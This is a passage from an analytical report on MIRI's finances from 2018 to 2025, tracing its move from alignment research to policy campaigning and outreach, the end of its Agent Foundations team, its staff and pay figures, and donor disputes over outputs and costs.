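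The two gifts were worth almost four times as much as the fundraiser. MIRI wrote that the gifts and the fundraiser together had "roughly tripled" its reserves. The published figures suggest a somewhat smaller increase, from the $10 million it had expected to about $26 million, or 2.6 times. Adding the match and the two gifts to the audited net assets gives about $27 million before any spending in 2026, which is enough for 3.4 years at the median budget and not far below the 2021 peak.

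## What the spending paid for

MIRI spent $43.0 million from 2018 to 2024. At the start of that period, its main work was technical research on AI alignment, much of which it never published. By 2025, it was spending more than twice as much on outreach as on research, and most of its research was about how governments could regulate or halt AI development.

### From alignment research to public campaigning

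In 2017 MIRI started new research projects to find a basis for advanced AI other than gradient descent, the method of small repeated corrections that developers use to train neural networks. MIRI's researchers hoped the result would be easier to understand and align. By December 2019, MIRI had doubled the size of its alignment research team in two years (MIRI 2019). Its spending on salaries rose from $1.9 million in 2018 to $4.1 million in 2020.

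MIRI then stopped focusing mainly on these projects. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, its executive director at the time, wrote that the effort had "largely failed". He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, no longer had enough hope in it to continue. Soares was unsure whether MIRI had done the work badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong.

Outsiders cannot settle this because MIRI kept most of the research private. It published some other work in 2020, such as infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities one has considered, but warned that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole. MIRI spent $17.4 million from 2018 to 2020, and donors have to rely mostly on its own assessment of its largest project in those years.

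Some researchers left as MIRI moved away from the work that suited them. Others tried to rescue the old projects or started new ones. Spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.3 million in 2022, but spending on salaries fell by only 14%. About three quarters of the drop came from other costs, which in 2020 had included moving staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic.

In 2021 and 2022 MIRI looked for a better plan, supported its older research on a smaller scale and wrote more about why it thought the situation was so bad. It also helped set up a shared office for other AI safety groups. MIRI adopted a new plan in 2023, which Malo Bourgon explained in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* a few months after he became chief executive. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and the public and politicians had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. An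 article by Yudkowsky in *TIME*, which called for a worldwide ban on large AI training runs, had been the magazine's most-read page for a week. MIRI would now work towards an international agreement to halt progress on smarter-than-human AI, and policy and communications would probably take priority over research.

One colleague disagreed in a footnote. This person thought research was still what MIRI could do best in the medium and long term, and wanted more technical work to support regulation, for example on safety standards. MIRI moved partly in that direction. *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024) announced a two-person technical governance team, which MIRI hoped to expand to between five and eight people by the end of the year. The communications team was also growing. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, its manager, Duleba (2024), described its objective as convincing major powers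 to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

### The end of the Agent Foundations team

MIRI parted ways with its Agent Foundations team at the end of June 2024. The team worked on the mathematical theory of agents, which had been MIRI's main research focus from 2013 until the 2017 projects began. In a newsletter that month, MIRI wrote that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about such work producing significant results in time. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group that raised its own money under MIRI's legal umbrella, as AI Impacts did, but decided against both.

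Abram Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" his team. The decision process had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, so MIRI's 2024 spending on the team bought less research than the salaries would suggest.

One reader of the newsletter on the forum LessWrong had drafted an open letter against the decision, but changed their mind after talking to the team and concluded that the researchers would be better off raising money and setting their own agenda elsewhere. Another asked why an organisation that wanted to pause AI would drop the kind of research a pause was supposed to make time for. A MIRI employee answered that the leadership wasn't hopeful enough about this line of work to keep supporting it, though the employee personally thought the work did more good than harm. MIRI would still fund some alignment research.

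MIRI did not cite a lack of money, and it ended that year with more than $15 million in net assets.

### Spending by purpose

The audits for 2024 and 2025 show how quickly MIRI moved its money after the change of strategy.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Research | $5,098,504 | $3,249,353 | $1,759,293 |
| Outreach | $948,460 | $1,758,514 | $3,804,017 |
| Management and general | $871,300 | $1,450,823 | $2,006,109 |
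| Fundraising | $158,442 | $22,430 | $86,223 |
| Total | $7,076,706 | $6,481,120 | $7,655,642 |

MIRI dates its change of strategy to 2023, when research was still 72% of its spending and outreach was 13%. By 2025, research had fallen to 23% and outreach had risen to 50%. The article and interviews that persuaded MIRI to change course came when it was spending less than $1 million a year on outreach.

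ProPublica's summaries of the returns for 2018 to 2022 list total spending and salaries but don't break spending down by purpose. Salaries made up 53% of spending in each year from 2018 to 2020, 58% in 2021 and 66% in 2022.

The research line understates how far MIRI moved away from alignment, because MIRI counts most of its technical governance work as research. In its 2024 return, MIRI describes the whole research programme as technical work in support of AI governance. The three publications it names are about testing AI systems for dangerous abilities, making the assumptions behind such tests explicit, and verifying international agreements. Not all of the $3.2 million for 2024 went to governance, though, because it also covers six months of the Agent Foundations team. By the end of 2025, MIRI was supporting only "a small amount" of alignment research (MIRI, 2025). Spending on alignment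 must therefore have fallen by more than the research line, which dropped 65% between 2023 and 2025, unless very little of the 2023 research was about alignment.

AI Impacts, which MIRI probably also counts as research, doesn't explain the decline in research spending. Even if all the restricted money that MIRI released in these years, apart from the MKR gift, went to AI Impacts, the cost of MIRI's own research still fell by 65%, from $4.1 million in 2023 to $1.4 million in 2025.

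### What the new outreach money bought

Outreach costs more than doubled in 2025. The communications team's main project was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. It reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list.

| Outreach costs | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
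| Salaries | $1,405,632 | $1,841,414 |
| Contractors | $100,906 | $988,832 |
| Advertising | $250 | $350,208 |
| Conferences | $27,543 | $162,200 |
| Travel | $24,590 | $82,532 |

Contractors and advertising account for about 60% of the increase, but the audit doesn't show how much of this was for the book. MIRI recorded $377,593 from book sales and royalties in 2025, and wrote that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it brought in. The book was a means of influencing policy, so its sales are a poor measure of whether the money was well spent.

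Management costs also more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, but part of the increase is rent for an office that other staff use too. MIRI had free office space in 2023, took on a lease in 2024, and charges nearly all of the rent to management. It got back $243,975 in 2025 by sharing the space.

Very little of the spending was lobbying in the legal sense. MIRI reported $56,933 for 2024 and none for the previous three years. A member of its communications team wrote, in reply to a question from Roko (2024) on the EA Forum, that MIRI's charitable status limits its work in Washington. But the legal ceiling on lobbying for a charity of MIRI's size was $475,435 in 2024, about eight times what it spent.

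### Did research headcount fall?

MIRI probably had fewer researchers as its research budget fell, but the staff count on Form 990 is weak evidence for this. The form counts everyone a charity employed at any point in the year, regardless of their job or how long they held it. The figures MIRI has published elsewhere mostly cover single teams.

| Date | What is known about staff numbers |
|---|---|
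| December 2019 | Alignment research team twice as large as two years earlier |
| 2020 | Largest total staff of any year from 2019 to 2024 |
| 2022 | 32 people employed at some point in the year |
| April 2024 | Two people on the technical governance team |
| 2024 | 28 people employed at some point in the year |
| December 2025 | About seven full-time communications staff |

The 2022 count of 32 comes from Intellispect. The drop to 28 in 2024 could have happened in any department, and it may understate the change because turnover was high that year. The Agent Foundations researchers left in June, and the MIRI Technical Governance Team says Aaron Scher joined in July. The 2024 count includes people who never worked at MIRI at the same time, so MIRI probably had fewer than 28 staff on any given day.

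Salaries are better evidence. Research salaries fell 45%, from $2.3 million in 2024 to $1.3 million in 2025, while outreach salaries rose 31%. But MIRI divides salaries according to how people spend their time, so the research figure can fall without anyone leaving. Yudkowsky and Soares together received $836,584 in 2024, and MIRI counts both in its communications team. If they moved much of their time from research to the book in 2025, that could explain a large part of the fall.

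MIRI lost researchers after 2020 and a whole team in 2024, and the new governance team was small. The departures make the claim convincing, though it is still unclear how many researchers MIRI had in any given year.

### What the pay figures mean

Pay for officers and key employees appears to have risen sharply in 2024. ProPublica, which labels this line "Executive Compensation", puts it at 48% of MIRI's spending that year, up from 19% in 2023. Someone who saw only this line might think executives were taking half the budget.

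| Year | Officers and key employees | Other salaries | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2018 | $330,490 | $1,612,007 | $1,942,497 |
| 2019 | $418,450 | $2,795,034 | $3,213,484 |
| 2020 | $419,943 | $3,694,257 | $4,114,200 |
| 2021 | $448,062 | $3,528,898 | $3,976,960 |
| 2022 | $536,744 | $3,003,402 | $3,540,146 |
| 2023 | $1,312,328 | $2,810,326 | $4,122,654 |
| 2024 | $3,132,826 | $1,173,478 | $4,306,304 |

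Officer and key-employee pay rose by $1.82 million in 2024, mostly because MIRI changed whom it counted in that category. Other salaries fell by $1.64 million, so total salaries rose by only about $184,000, or 4%. The totals for 2023 and 2024 match the salaries in the audits to within a dollar.

Until 2022, the officers' compensation line in the returns equals the pay and benefits of Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon. The 2023 figure equals the pay of those three plus Alexander Vermeer, the chief operating officer, and Benya Fallenstein, a research fellow. These five received $1.51 million in 2024, about half of that year's figure, and the rest must be for other staff. The 2024 figure also exceeds the $2.73 million in reportable pay for all eleven salaried people named in the return, so MIRI must have included some benefits or some people it did not name.

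These people weren't all managers, either. MIRI charged $2.70 million of the $3.13 million to research and outreach.

Average pay rose, however. Total salaries divided by the number of people employed at any point in the year came to about $111,000 per person in 2022 and $154,000 in 2024. This measure is crude because someone who worked for a month counts as much as someone who worked all year.

Yudkowsky's raise in 2023 accounts for more than three fifths of that year's growth in salaries. He received $125,000 in 2018, $188,233 in 2022, $573,477 in 2023 and $599,970 in 2024, not counting benefits. His listed role also changed in 2023, from director and secretary to chair and head researcher.

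MIRI did not explain the amount in its 2024 return, leaving the space for explanations about pay blank. Elsewhere in the return, it says the board set the pay of officers and directors by consensus after looking at industry salary data, and that members with a conflict of interest took no part in the discussion or the vote. The procedure is sensible, but donors can't tell from it which jobs the board used for comparison or why Yudkowsky's pay tripled in 2023.

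Edward Kmett earned about $600,000 at MIRI before Yudkowsky did. He was its best-paid employee in every year from 2018 to 2021. His pay rose from $221,795 to $599,902 over that time, and he is not on the 2022 list. ProPublica gives his title only as "Employee". MIRI did not discuss his pay or Yudkowsky's in its strategy posts of 2020 and 2024.

The 2024 return also lists large amounts of "other compensation" for two Agent Foundations researchers, $222,834 for Scott Garrabrant and $132,111 for Demski. No other salaried person in the list received more than $28,751 under this heading. MIRI does not explain these amounts in the return.

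### The dispute over outputs and costs

People had questioned MIRI's output before a commenter asked it for a list of outputs and budgets during the 2025 fundraiser. In the LessWrong discussion of the mid-2024 newsletter, one critic thought MIRI's output was low for its budget and staff, and suggested that it might be too worried about its reputation. Another commenter, who supported the turn to policy, agreed that MIRI had produced little for its size and said they would be "fairly disappointed" if that was still true in three to six months. Others asked for a review of what the Agent Foundations work had achieved and for an updated staff page.

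In the reply to Roko, the communications employee wrote that the change of strategy was a large part of why 2024 had looked "quieter, from the outside", and that most of the team's effort was going into long projects that MIRI would announce later.

In 2025 MIRI published the book and a long online supplement, a research agenda for technical governance, and a draft international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. An assessment of the new teams based on their first year would have missed most of what they were working on.

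MIRI spent $5.6 million on outreach across 2024 and 2025, but donors can't tell how much of that went to the book. They can't easily judge the results, either. MIRI reports that members of Congress told it the book had influenced their thinking, but it also thinks it is too early to be confident about the book's impact. In December 2025, MIRI was still looking for someone to measure which of its communications were working.

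MIRI wants to try unusual projects without justifying each one. That is a much better reason not to promise results in advance than not to report costs afterwards, because MIRI could publish what the book cost without committing itself to anything.

MIRI gave donors more detail about its plans for 2026. The median budget had $3.2 million for outreach, $2.3 million for research and $2.6 million for operations. Staff would account for $2.1 million of the research budget, which is nearly all of it, and $2.0 million of the outreach budget, leaving more than a third for other costs.
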